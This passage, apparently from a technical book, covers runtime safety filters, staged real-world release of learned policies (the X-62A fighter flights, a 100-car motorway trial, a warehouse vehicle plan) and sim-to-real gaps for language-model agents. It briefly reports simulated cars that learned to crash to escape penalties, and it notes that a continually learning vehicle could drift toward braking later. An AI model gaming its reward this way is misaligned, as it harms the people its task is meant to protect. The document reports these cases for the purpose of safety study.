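At $\lambda = 0$ the policy would have full control, and at $\lambda = 1$ only the backup command is applied. The constant $\beta$ sets how late and how sharply the backup takes over. Suppose the vehicle is driving towards a person at 2 metres per second. The policy outputs an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the backup command is to brake at 4 metres per second squared, and $\beta$ is 5 per metre.

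| Distance to the person | Predicted distance after full braking ($h_I$) | $\lambda$ | Blended acceleration, in m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m | 0.007 | +0.97 |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m | 0.08 | +0.59 |
| 0.7 m | 0.2 m | 0.37 | −0.84 |
| 0.5 m | 0 m | 1 | −4.0 |

The proof that the machine stays in the safe set relies on the last row. At the edge of the set, the command is the backup manoeuvre itself, which by definition still works from there. Blending also doesn't require solving an optimisation problem at every step or finding derivatives of $h_I$, which would take a lot of computation for an aircraft model with many variables.

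### Fourteen tests in a fighter jet

Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails with the US Air Force Test Pilot School on the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter jet. Guardrails passed all 14 test points, flown over five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. An AI pilot can also fly the aircraft, but in these tests a human pilot gave the unsafe commands, often deliberately trying to break the limits.

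In one test, the aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. The pilot tried to climb above the upper limit and then dive below the lower one, but the aircraft stayed within them. $\lambda$ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control. In another test, the pilot flew straight at a geofence, a virtual boundary. Guardrails turned the aircraft parallel to it, then held that course for about 25 seconds while the pilot tried to roll towards the boundary. The last test combined the geofence with limits on altitude and acceleration, and the pilot tried to break them several times in ten minutes.

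Every test point passed, but the measured acceleration still overshot its limits, which ranged from 0.2 to 4 g, by fractions of a g. For this limit, Guardrails only clipped the command, assuming the aircraft would follow it with a simple lag, but the real actuators were more complicated. Singletary and colleagues suggest either a safety margin or a better actuator model. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, and the filter intervened earlier than necessary near the lower altitude limit.

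A pilot who is trying to break the limits tests a filter harder than a well-behaved policy would. But the flights don't show how well Guardrails works with a neural network, whose commands can change much faster than a pilot's. Independent tests would also be valuable, because Singletary is chief executive of 3Laws, a company that develops this kind of safety technology.

### Filtering a network that had not been trained for safety

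Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) put a filter around a learned policy in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*. They trained neural networks in simulation to fly a small spacecraft around another and inspect 99 points on its surface. The reward was based on points inspected and fuel used, and the training enforced no safety limits. The filter, added after training, kept the spacecraft from colliding, straying too far or flying too fast. In the laboratory, a small four-rotor drone (quadrotor) flew the spacecraft's movements at reduced scale.

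The network and filter first ran on simulated positions while the quadrotor only followed the resulting path. The filter intervened often to enforce the speed limits and kept the simulated spacecraft safe. The network continued its task but did not inspect every point. It used less fuel than it had without the filter.

In a separate test of the filter, the researchers replaced the network with a controller that steered straight for a collision. The filter held the simulated spacecraft at the minimum distance of 10 metres, but the quadrotor did not follow the path exactly and came closer than that. The filter could not react because it received only the simulated position.

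The researchers then repeated the collision test with the quadrotor's measured position as input. Both the simulated and the real craft broke the limit slightly, but they settled near 10 metres and did not collide. With measured positions, the network's thrust commands became jerky and the quadrotor drifted towards a wall of the laboratory, with or without the spacecraft filter, which had no rule about walls. A second filter, which used a model of the quadrotor and the positions of the walls, prevented the crash.

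Dunlap and colleagues describe one flight per set-up, so their experiments don't provide a failure rate. They show that a filter can keep a network that wasn't trained for safety within its limits when the filter's information is correct, and that measurement errors and hazards missing from that information weaken this protection.

### The filter's own reality gap

The filter's model of the machine can be wrong in the same way as the simulator. Suppose an engineer takes the warehouse vehicle's braking deceleration from the simulator, which gives 4 metres per second squared. The vehicle should then stop from 2 metres per second in 0.5 metres, so a filter that brakes 0.6 metres before a person seems to leave 10 centimetres to spare. If the real floor allows only 2.5 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs 0.8 metres to stop and hits the person at 1 metre per second, even though the filter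 worked as designed.

Guardrails would make the same mistake with this model. When the person is 0.7 metres away, the table above gives a predicted distance of 0.2 metres after full braking. On the real floor that distance would be −0.1 metres, yet the blended command is still braking only gently. Kim and colleagues warn of this kind of failure on robot arms, where a policy may keep its skill on the real hardware but trigger interventions too late.

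*Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (Morton, Mohnot and Pavone, 2026) measures how safety depends on where filters are applied. The robot, a Unitree G1 humanoid, runs a learned policy that imitates human movements. One filter corrects the movement the policy is supposed to imitate, and another corrects the motor torques after the policy has acted. The table shows simulated results for one policy, with 100 trials per entry. The depths are averages of the deepest violation in each trial.

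| Filter | Robot's own parts collide | Hand goes too low over a table |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6% of the time, 97 mm deep | 20.6%, 424 mm |
| On the movement to imitate | 8.5%, 12 mm | 12.6%, 100 mm |
| On the motor torques | 0.35%, 0.5 mm | 0.28%, 0.09 mm |
| Both | 0.02%, 0.03 mm | 0.05%, 0.02 mm |

On the real robot, the torque filter alone allowed small violations of the table limit, particularly during fast movements. Morton and colleagues name delay, noise and model errors as the main differences from simulation. They recommend using both filters, because one fails when the policy doesn't follow the corrected movement closely and the other fails when the physics model is wrong.

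A buffer can absorb small errors. In tests of *ORN-CBF* (2025), a learned filter, the safety value on a real ground robot sometimes dipped slightly below zero because of noise and model errors, but a small buffer zone prevented collisions. For the warehouse vehicle, the minimum braking distance could be

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a_{\min}} + v\,t_{\text{delay}} + e_{\text{sensor}},$$

where $a_{\min}$ is the weakest braking measured in the operating domain, $t_{\text{delay}}$ the longest delay between sensing and braking, and $e_{\text{sensor}}$ the largest distance error. With 2.5 metres per second squared, 0.1 seconds and 5 centimetres, the vehicle has to brake 1.05 metres before a person. This is more than twice the distance that the simulator suggested.

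A buffer doesn't help if the scanner misses a person altogether, because the filter then calculates a large margin to the nearest object the scanner did detect. Many demonstrations avoid this problem. The X-62A's geofence was a line on a map, cameras around the laboratory tracked Dunlap's quadrotor, and Morton and colleagues assumed that they knew the position and shape of the obstacles. A warehouse filter should therefore have its own sensor, preferably of a different type from the policy's, so that dark clothing doesn't hide a person from both.

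A filter trained inside a learned world model may also allow a dangerous command if the model wrongly predicts a safe outcome. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes adjusting the filter as prediction errors appear, but tests this only in simulation.

### Policies that keep pushing against the filter

A filter can also make the machine jerk back and forth, which engineers call chattering. This can happen because a policy trained without overrides may keep outputting the same unsafe command, which the filter blocks each time. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, saw the effect on a real Crazyflie drone. A policy trained without the filter followed its path poorly once the filter was active, while one trained with the filter flew more smoothly and accurately.

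*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) changes the training of a drone policy in three ways. A safety filter corrects the policy's commands during training, the policy loses reward in proportion to the squared size of each correction, and every run starts in a state from which the filter can keep the drone safe. The paper uses the same filter in deployment, so that the policy learns tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides. This supports the earlier advice from Aljalbout and colleagues to run matching safety software in simulation and on the robot.

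A policy trained with a filter may come to depend on it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues regard this as acceptable as long as the filter stays on, and note that penalising corrections reduces the dependence. A machine with such a policy should not start if its filter is off or faulty.

Some situations need more planning than a filter provides. When Morton and colleagues' simulated humanoid had to pass under a bar at head height, it could crouch forward or bend backward. Both movements avoided the bar, but bending backward made the robot unstable. Their filter checks only the next step, so it can't predict which movement will keep the robot stable. They also describe a humanoid standing still as an obstacle approaches. If the filter has to keep both feet on the ground, no permitted movement avoids the collision. Their software then relaxes the limit so that it can still return a command, and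 the robot keeps running without its safety guarantee. Operators should log every such case and treat it as a safety failure, even if no collision occurs.

### Do restrictions cost performance?

Oh and colleagues prove that filters need not make policies slower to train or worse at their tasks, as many researchers fear they do. Their proof assumes a perfect filter, which intervenes only when a command would take the machine out of the largest possible safe set. A policy trained with this filter can eventually earn as much reward as the best policy that never breaks the limits. The policy needs no information about the filter, which becomes part of its environment.

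They tested the idea on a simulated car with two tasks, repeating each experiment with five random seeds. One of their filters simulates the requested command followed by a backup policy, and accepts the command only if the car can still come to a safe stop. Training with this filter produced no violations, and the policies earned at least as much reward as those from two standard methods. A second filter, which relied on a neural network's estimate of safety, allowed some violations, though fewer than either standard method.

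The proof compares the filtered policy only with other safe policies. A vehicle that takes risks around people may well deliver more pallets, and no filter can match that without allowing the same risks. A perfect filter would also need an exact model of how the real machine behaves. The warehouse vehicle's filter has to be designed for the weakest braking in the operating domain, so the vehicle slows down too early on a clean floor. Oh and colleagues' result suggests that this lost time comes from uncertainty about the machine, and the team can reduce it by measuring the floor and brakes more accurately.

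### Testing the restriction on hardware

The filter that restricts a policy's actions needs separate tests, because a good policy rarely triggers it and ordinary trial runs therefore reveal little about whether it works.

1. **Measure the machine.** Brake from top speed with the heaviest load on the dustiest permitted floor, and use the worst result in the filter's model. Measure the delay between detection and braking as well.
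2. **Put the limit where crossing it is harmless.** The minimum altitude in the X-62A tests was far above the ground. The warehouse team can use a foam dummy in an empty aisle, with a separate emergency stop as a second layer of protection.
3. **Replace the policy with a bad one.** The test pilot attacked the limits on purpose, and Dunlap and colleagues used a controller that aimed for a collision. For the vehicle, a script that always commands full speed towards the dummy will do.
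4. **Raise the speed gradually.** The humanoid's torque filter broke its limit mainly during fast movements, so a slow test could have missed the problem.
5. **Add disturbances and faults.** Push the machine, shift its load, cover a sensor and delay its messages. A filter that loses its sensor data should stop the vehicle.
6. **Bring back the real policy.** Look for chattering, count the interventions and check what the policy does after each one.

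An independent instrument should measure the distance to the limit in all these tests. In Dunlap and colleagues' first collision test, the filter received a safe position while the real quadrotor was inside the forbidden zone.

Tests like these can save a lot of time. Showing directly that the warehouse vehicle touches someone in at most 1 shift in 1,000 takes about 3,000 shifts without a contact. Suppose instead that the vehicle completes 300 shifts without the filter intervening, and the filter then passes 30 deliberate emergency tests. The exact formula behind the rule of three gives upper limits of 1.0% for the share of shifts in which the policy needs the filter and 9.5% for the share of emergencies in which the filter fails. If each shift has at most one emergency, the contact rate is at most $0.010 \times 0.095 = 0.00095$, or just under 1 shift in 1,000. Each limit holds with 95% confidence,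 so both hold together with at least 90% confidence.

The multiplication is valid only if the filter works as well in real emergencies as in the tests. Dust can make it invalid by causing the policy to brake too late while also weakening the filter's braking. The 30 emergency tests should therefore take place on the worst floor in the operating domain.

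## Releasing the policy in stages

Tests with a foam dummy can't reproduce a busy shift, which has real workers, changing loads and eight hours for small faults to build up. Developers therefore release a policy in stages. Each stage makes one more part of the test real, and the policy moves to the next stage only if it meets a condition the team set in advance, called a gate.

Staging limits harm because people take time to notice a fault and react to it. Suppose a hidden fault makes each warehouse vehicle touch someone in 1 shift in 50, and the first report takes a day to reach the engineers. A fleet of 30 vehicles working 90 shifts a day would cause, on average, about 1.8 more contacts before anyone stopped it, compared with 0.06 for a single vehicle working three shifts.

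### Seven stages and their gates

| Stage | Errors it can newly reveal | Evidence needed to move on | What sends the policy back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software simulation | Weaknesses in conditions the team thought of | The policy meets its cost limit in every held-out simulator and in a second physics engine | A violation in conditions that could occur on site |
| Hardware-in-the-loop test | Delays, lost messages, overloaded computers, mistakes in installing the policy | Outputs match those in training, delays stay within the assumed maximum, every injected fault leads to a safe stop | A late command or an unsafe response to a fault |
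| Shadow mode | Real sensor errors, unfamiliar situations | Engineers can explain every serious disagreement with the driver | A command that would probably have caused harm |
| Closed site, human ready to take over | Errors in braking, steering and contact | The machine completes the planned manoeuvres, and its safety filter stops deliberately bad commands | A takeover that was needed to prevent harm |
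| Narrow operating domain | People's reactions to the machine | Enough runs to pass a statistical test | Any contact, or too many filter interventions |
| Gradual widening | Effects of new conditions and of more machines | The same evidence for each added condition | The same events, or a fault that appears only in a larger fleet |
| Monitoring with rollback | Wear, seasons, changing habits | Harm and intervention rates stay within their limits, for as long as the policy runs | A rate above its limit |

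In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the vehicle's own computer and brake controller run against a simulated warehouse. Such a test could have shown before the first flight that the interceptor aircraft's software delivered updates too slowly. It can also catch a faulty installation. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) fed the same inputs to the original neural network and to the version installed in the car's software, and compared the outputs before a motorway trial. But hardware-in-the-loop testing does not correct the simulator's errors in modelling the floor and people.

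On the closed site, the policy's own commands move the machine for the first time. A human supervisor will sometimes take over too early, but it is better to err in that direction. To find out whether a takeover was necessary, engineers can load the recorded situation into the simulator and let the policy continue from there.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the policy receives live sensor data while a human or an older controller drives. Software records the policy's commands without carrying them out, so engineers can test the policy on real dust, glare and dark clothing at no added risk. Shadow mode would probably have exposed the problem with the interceptor's clock input, because that problem arose while the pilot was flying.

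Engineers can test a safety system in the same way. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes a flight test called Have Raider, in which an automatic collision-avoidance system recorded when it would have acted but did not act. The safety pilot remained responsible for avoiding collisions.

The weakness of shadow mode is that the policy's decisions don't affect what happens next. Suppose a driver starts braking two metres before a person, while the policy would have waited until half a metre. At half a metre, the driver has almost stopped the vehicle, so the policy's command to brake looks sensible. Averaged over the whole approach, the two seem to agree well. The team should therefore examine the first disagreement in each encounter, because everything recorded after it depends on what the driver did.

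People also react to whoever is driving, so a worker who steps aside after catching the driver's eye may not do so when the driver's seat is empty. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) gives a commercial example of the same problem. Each time the ride-sharing company Lyft matches a driver with a passenger, the driver moves, which changes the matches available afterwards. Records made under an old matching policy don't contain the driver positions that a new one would produce.

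Before its full rollout, Lyft dealt with this by running switchback experiments, which alternate between the old and new algorithms over time. A warehouse could alternate policies by shift, but only once the new policy is safe enough to drive.

### A laboratory stage in research

*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) presents a research version of staged release for a four-legged robot that navigates furnished rooms using a camera. The researchers modelled the middle stage on companies' test tracks and test warehouses.

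1. **Sim.** The robot trains in 500 simulated rooms with randomly placed furniture. It learns one policy for reaching the target and a backup policy for staying away from obstacles. Collisions don't matter yet.
2. **Lab.** Training continues in 1,000 rooms with realistic layouts. The backup policy now takes over whenever the software predicts that the next action would lead to a collision.
3. **Real.** Before deployment, the researchers calculate a minimum success rate and a minimum safety rate for rooms the robot has never seen.

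The calculation applies to a family of slightly different policies, from which the software picks one at random for each run. A standard bound of this type is

$$R \;\ge\; \hat R_N - \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL} + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}} ,$$

where $R$ is the success rate in new rooms, $\hat R_N$ the rate in the $N$ Lab rooms, and $\delta$ the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. KL measures how far Lab training has moved the family from its Sim version. Even if Lab training changes nothing, a $\delta$ of 0.01 costs 6.6 percentage points with 1,000 rooms and 19.5 with 100. This is why Hsu and colleagues need at least a few hundred rooms for a useful result.

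They then tested the robot three times in each of ten real indoor spaces.

| | Calculated minimum | Unseen simulated rooms | Real rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the target safely | 70.1% | 78.6% | 76.7% |
| Did not collide | 70.8% | 79.4% | 86.7% |

The real results are above the calculated minimum, but they come from only 30 runs. The usual 95% confidence interval for the share of runs without a collision is 69% to 96%, and the uncertainty is greater than that because the runs were repeated in the same room. A comparison policy without a backup had a calculated minimum success rate of 29.7% and reached the target in 43.3% of real runs, so the calculation at least predicted which policy would do worse.

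Few universities have hundreds of real rooms for training, so the "Lab" was a realistic simulation. The bound assumes that real rooms resemble the Lab rooms, and the formula doesn't account for any difference between them. Even with a minimum of 70.8%, up to 29% of runs could end in a collision, which is far too many for a warehouse. As a gate, the bound would be useful mainly for rejecting bad policies early.

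In one real room, the backup policy kept steering the robot away from the centre, and the robot failed to reach the target in all three runs. It reached the target with a less cautious setting. A deployer who makes such a change on site has a new policy and should return it to the Lab stage, because the calculated minimum no longer applies.

### From simulated dogfights to a fighter jet

The best-known staged release took AI pilots from a simulator to a fighter aircraft in under three years. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, began its Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019. The programme and its successors replaced simulated parts of the test with real ones over several years.

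| Date | Part that became real | Remaining protection or simplification |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | None; an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator | Everything was simulated |
| December 2022 | The aircraft, an X-62A | Simulated opponents and weapons, safety pilot |
| 2023 | The opponent, an F-16 with a crew | The agent received the opponent's data directly, safety pilot |
| April 2026 | Infrared sensor readings of the target | Special test aircraft |
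| Mid-2026 | A modified F-16 from the standard fleet | Pilot who can switch the AI off |

Further ground tests took place between the 2020 contest and the flights. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) lists them as software simulation, hardware-in-the-loop simulation and work with computer-generated aircraft. Search, a test pilot, describes the process as slow and rigorous.

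In a safety analysis for a similar planned test, Hobbs and colleagues explain how the X-62A, the modified F-16 that later carried the Guardrails filter, protects its crew. Experiments are limited to part of the aircraft's normal range of speeds and manoeuvres, which leaves the safety pilot room to recover. If the aircraft exceeds those limits, automatic "safety trips" switch off the experimental controller and restore the ordinary F-16 controls. The safety pilot can also take over at any time. The planned test also required daylight, clear weather and a minimum altitude, and its lead aircraft could be simulated by computer before a real one was used.

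The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counts 12 flights with AI agents between 1 and 16 December 2022, split between DARPA's programme and one of its own. The agents fought simulated opponents while staying inside real airspace boundaries. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the teams had no major problems but found some differences from the simulated results. The announcement gives no details, so outsiders can't judge how large the differences were. An official told AFRL that the safety trips allowed engineers to update an agent with flight data and fly it again within hours.

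In 2023, the X-62A flew dogfights against a crewed F-16. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the pilots began with defensive manoeuvres before moving on to nose-to-nose attacks. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds apart, about as long as a person needs to notice a danger and react, so a safety pilot alone would have been weak protection.

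The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights, which is encouraging, but the programme had only 21 test flights. Even if every flight had included a dogfight, pilots might still need to switch off the AI in up to 13% of flights, by the exact form of the rule of three. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights, so they tested a series of different systems. The flights are good evidence that this arrangement of aircraft, limits and pilots can test unproven agents safely, but much weaker evidence that any particular agent is safe without it.

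### Why the programme skipped a stage

DARPA had planned to fly smaller aircraft before a full-size jet but skipped this phase. Ryan Hefron, its programme manager at the time, said that going straight to the X-62A saved a year or more and gave feedback under real flight conditions.

The usual argument for a smaller aircraft is that nobody is on board, so a crash destroys only the aircraft. It would also have exposed some software faults more cheaply. But a small aircraft responds differently to its controls, so the agents would have needed another round of training and testing for the F-16. Search similarly argues that conclusions from simulators for small drones would probably not hold for high-performance aircraft, which differ in speed and agility.

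The decision to skip the phase looks reasonable because the X-62A's safety pilot, restricted flight range and automatic trips already reduced the same risk, and none of them depended on the agent. A warehouse operator whose vehicle has no independent brake can't use the same argument for skipping the closed aisle. The absence of an accident doesn't prove the decision was sound, since even a risky shortcut usually causes no accident the first time.

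### The 2026 flights

Unlike pilots in combat, the early X-62A agents received all the necessary data about the opponent directly, according to Search, rather than working it out from sensor readings. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in April 2026, AI agents on the X-62A used an infrared sensor instead and completed 27 intercepts of airborne targets over eight flights.

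In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 converted from the standard fleet. The conversion kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged and gives the pilot a switch to change between human and AI control. Tests with several aircraft are to follow. With the kit, testing no longer depends on a single, specially built aircraft, but the switch is a new part that needs its own tests.

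Other countries may not use a special test aircraft. In November 2026, Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reported that the Swedish manufacturer Saab had flown simulation-trained agents on its Gripen E, an operational fighter, without a dedicated experimental aircraft.

### A hundred cars on a public motorway

In a civilian trial in November 2022, Jang and colleagues ran a simulation-trained cruise controller on 100 Nissan Rogues among ordinary drivers on Interstate 24 near Nashville. They wanted to smooth out stop-and-go waves, in which dense traffic repeatedly stops and restarts for no visible reason. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) calls this trial the largest field test of automated vehicles for this purpose.

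*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a simulator that replayed recorded motorway drives on a single lane. This left out lane changes, so the researchers added them with a separate model fitted to data. Early in training, the simulated cars learned to crash in order to avoid further penalties, and the researchers had to revise the reward.

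Several safeguards limited the final policy on the road.

- It could change only two settings of the car's own adaptive cruise control, the maximum speed and the following distance. The factory system still did the braking.
- Software kept the speed setting between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second, and always between 20 and 73 mph.
- A trained driver sat in every car. Of 702 people who responded to the announcement, 170 completed the training.
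- The policy was meant to run only in the westbound direction, where the morning congestion occurs.

The factory cruise control was the most important safeguard, because the policy didn't receive the distance to the car ahead, only whether there was one within about 80 metres. Even in stopped traffic, the lowest speed the policy could set was 20 mph, so only the cruise control or the driver kept the car from driving into the one in front.

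The team increased the number of cars during the week and tried out changes on a small group first.

| Day | Cars running the learned policy | Problems that Jang and colleagues list |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 5 | Slow response to commands, missing target speeds, unreliable detection of westbound travel, wrong speed setting at standstill |
| Tuesday | 8 | None; bad weather kept the main fleet off the road |
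| Wednesday | More than 80, plus 10 in a trial set-up | Some eastbound places identified as westbound, server offline for about 10 minutes |
| Thursday | More than 80, plus 10 with a fix | Server slow or not responding |
| Friday | 100 | None |

The check that the car was heading west shows why testing in real traffic was necessary. It originally compared successive satellite positions, which works well when the car is moving. In stationary traffic, small position errors made the car appear to be travelling the wrong way. The final version compared the last ten positions with a map and took a majority vote.

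The jump from 8 cars to more than 80 was large, and the faults on Wednesday and Thursday affected the main fleet. The faults appear to have been tolerable because the factory cruise control and the drivers didn't depend on the server. A team without that fallback would have needed to add cars in smaller steps.

The cars drove too few miles for the trial to show whether the policy makes driving safer or more dangerous. Over the last three days, they drove for roughly 800 hours in total, which is 24,000 miles at an average of 30 mph. Human drivers would have about 0.05 reported crashes over that distance at the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used. The published results concern traffic flow and fuel.

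Even those results are uncertain, because nobody knows how the traffic would have moved without the 100 cars. In one simulated traffic jam, fuel economy improved by 9.1%. On the road, vehicles close behind a controlled car used less fuel and varied their speed less than vehicles further back, but they also drove more slowly. Jang and colleagues describe these findings as preliminary.

### A release plan for the warehouse vehicle

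The same approach gives a short plan for the warehouse vehicle, whose limit is 0.001 contacts per shift. The team has ten vehicles, each working three shifts a day.

1. **Software simulation.** The policy meets the limit on every simulated floor in the operating domain, not just on average. A violation sends it back to training.
2. **Hardware in the loop, one full shift.** The time from laser reading to braking never exceeds the 0.1 seconds that the safety filter assumes. Engineers disconnect the scanner, the radio link and the policy's computer in turn, and the brakes must engage each time.
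3. **Shadow mode, 300 shifts.** Human drivers use all ten vehicles for ten days. If a driver brakes for a person while the policy would have accelerated, and the engineers can't show that this was harmless, the policy returns to training.
4. **Closed aisle at night.** The filter passes 30 emergency tests with a dummy on the worst permitted floor. The policy then makes deliveries around dummies at 0.5, 1 and finally 2 metres per second, with a supervisor holding a stop button. A contact with a dummy, or a stop that proves to have been necessary, ends the stage.
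5. **One aisle, 300 shifts.** Three vehicles work on a dry floor among trained staff, at no more than 1 metre per second. They must finish without a single filter intervention, which takes about five weeks.
6. **Widening, 300 shifts per step.** The team adds other aisles, then the full speed, then heavy loads, then visiting lorry drivers. With ten vehicles, each step takes ten days.

The earlier calculation, which combined 300 shifts with 30 emergency tests, puts the contact rate just under 1 in 1,000 shifts for a policy that passes the fourth and fifth stages. That figure applies only to the one aisle and its conditions, so each step that widens the release needs its own evidence. Adding one condition at a time also makes a new fault easier to trace, but the last steps must include combinations, such as a heavy load at full speed on a dusty floor.

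Shadow mode, the single aisle and the four widening steps together take about 12 weeks. Legally required tests can run within the same stages.

### Monitoring and rollback

After release, the team needs rules for when to withdraw the policy. Any contact with a person should stop the fleet at once. Filter interventions are more frequent, so they give an earlier warning. Suppose the team accepts interventions in 1% of shifts and withdraws the policy after four or more in any block of 100 shifts. If the true rate stays at 1%, each block has a 2% chance of a false alarm. If wear or a wet floor raises the rate to 5%, the team has about a 74% chance of detecting the change within one block.

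Rollback means returning to the last version of the policy that passed its gates. That version must still work with the current sensors and software, so the team should practise the switch before it needs to roll back. Vehicles should change policies only while parked. If a slippery floor caused the problem, the old policy may be no safer than the new one, and the vehicles should stay parked until someone has measured the braking distance.

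Some changes should send the policy back even if nothing has gone wrong.

| Change | Stage to return to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained policy or changed settings | Software simulation | It is a new policy, so earlier results don't count |
| New software elsewhere in the vehicle | Hardware in the loop | Delays and message formats may have changed |
| New or repositioned sensor | Hardware in the loop, then shadow mode | A small camera shift was enough to ruin the Breakout agent |
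| New site | Shadow mode | The layout, floor and local habits are different |
| New season | Closed aisle, then one aisle | Wet floors, cold batteries and dark winter clothing affect braking and sensing |
| Repaired brakes | Closed aisle | The filter relies on the old braking measurements |

A minor software update doesn't need another 12 weeks if the team can show that it leaves the policy's inputs, outputs and timing unchanged. A few days of hardware tests and a short period in one aisle would then be enough.

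### The cost of staging, and policies that keep learning

Staging is expensive and slow. Search estimates that the fighter programme required tens of millions of dollars, hundreds of experts and years of specialised work. To meet the schedule, teams sometimes gave up trying different learning methods. One team trained a new type of network for live flight within six months, but the team was working within a test programme that others had already built. Delay can also reduce safety if the machine that the new policy would replace is more dangerous. A team can save time by running stages on several vehicles at once, but it should not relax the requirements for passing a stage after the policy has failed them.

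More fundamentally, Behdin and colleagues object that a policy should keep learning after deployment if the world is too complex to master in training and a reward signal is still available. A fixed policy gradually becomes outdated because its own actions change its surroundings, conditions change by themselves, people change its goals, and situations arise that training did not cover. They count the reality gap as evidence for their view, because methods such as domain randomisation try to close it only during training.

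Lyft's matching policy learned from live results and brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. Cursor Tab, a program that suggests code, handled over 400 million requests a day, and each cycle of release, data collection and update took as little as an hour and a half. One update reduced the number of suggestions by 21% and raised the acceptance rate by 28%.

These systems get millions of useful signals from mistakes that do little harm, such as a bad suggestion that a programmer ignores. The warehouse vehicle would almost never receive the signal that matters most, a contact with a person, and each contact would be an injury that the release plan was supposed to prevent. But it would receive a reward for every fast delivery, so continued learning could slowly teach it to brake later.

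A one-time approval is also meaningless for a policy that keeps learning, because the policy controlling the vehicle is no longer the one that passed the gates. The simplest compromise is to let a copy learn from the fleet's records, freeze it every few months and put each frozen version through the stages. Dejavu, the test from Tangri and Calliess, suits this because it checks each frozen candidate on the current policy's data. The vehicle would then adapt more slowly than Behdin and colleagues want, perhaps too slowly for a sudden change in the weather.

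If a policy kept learning while it drove, reviewers would have to approve the speed caps, the filter and the rollback rules on the assumption that the policy may output any command. Mao and colleagues' four-legged robot, which kept learning with a physics-based controller as backup, is an early version of this design. For the warehouse vehicle, the main evidence would be the emergency tests with a script that always commands full speed. The 300 shifts without an intervention would count for little, because the policy would have changed since then.

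## Judging policies trained on simulated people, patients or software

The warehouse team can measure the grip of its floor and then use the laws of motion to calculate the stopping distance at any speed. No such law predicts how an angry customer will answer a question, and biology only partly predicts how a patient's blood sugar will respond to insulin. Developers therefore build simulated people largely from past records or from language models. Developers have little reason to trust the simulator in situations those records don't cover.

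Records can also mislead about cause and effect. Suppose doctors gave the largest insulin doses to patients with infections, which raise blood sugar, but didn't record the infections. A model fitted to these records will underestimate how strongly insulin lowers blood sugar, because blood sugar stayed high in the patients on large doses. A policy trained on that model would overdose patients who have no infection, and more records of the same kind wouldn't correct the model's error.

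People also react to the policy. If a shop's software agent gives a refund to anyone who complains three times, real customers will soon tell each other, which simulated customers never do. The simulator may also omit the outcome that matters. A diabetes simulator can score blood sugar after every meal, but the purpose of treatment is to prevent complications years later.

### Four gaps for software agents

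A language-model agent reads a request and acts through tools, such as programs that look up an order or send an email. Developers train and test these agents with simulated users, simulated tools and copies of websites. A wrong order in a copied web shop does no harm, because the copy resets after each run.

In *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that the resulting failures are the same problem roboticists have studied for years. They measure the performance gap as the simulated score minus the real one, so a positive value means the simulation overstated real performance. They trace the gap to differences in observations, actions, transitions and rewards.

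Their paper is a research agenda. The measurements come from *AgentRobustBench*, by a related team (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), who tested 21 models on 199 tool-use tasks disturbed in 22 ways. Each disturbance was based on a documented bug or a published study.

| Gap | On a robot | Disturbance for a software agent | Typical loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Noisy or blocked sensors | Typos, reworded requests and tool descriptions | Under 5 points |
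| Action | Motors that respond late or imprecisely | A second tool with the same name, or a very similar tool | 10 to 20 points |
| Transition | Wrong friction or mass | The first tool call returns an error, such as a timeout | About 30 points |
| Reward | A training score that omits part of the real goal | A tool whose name suggests speed or thrift, though its description lists a higher cost | About 40 points |

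The table is more useful as a checklist than as a ranking of dangers, because the losses depend on which disturbances the researchers chose. For example, their observation tests didn't include other languages. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which Qwen3-Next-80B made errors in 5.5% of English tasks and 46.5% of Chinese ones, while GPT-5 made errors in 13.5% and 28.5%. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in a value in Chinese where the tool expected English. All five models in the study made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, which suggests that poor knowledge of the language probably wasn't the main problem.

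The categories also overlap, since a misleading tool name reaches the agent as text and could equally count as an observation. The transition tests made the first call fail every time, but if 2% of calls fail on the real system, a 30-point loss in those cases lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.6 points.

Larger models were not reliably more robust. Tool errors lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 37.7 points and the smaller Qwen3-8B's by 29.3, each with an uncertainty of about 7 points. The open models had at most 32 billion parameters, and the only closed model was OpenAI's o4-mini from 2025, so today's strongest agents may do better.

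### When persistence is dangerous

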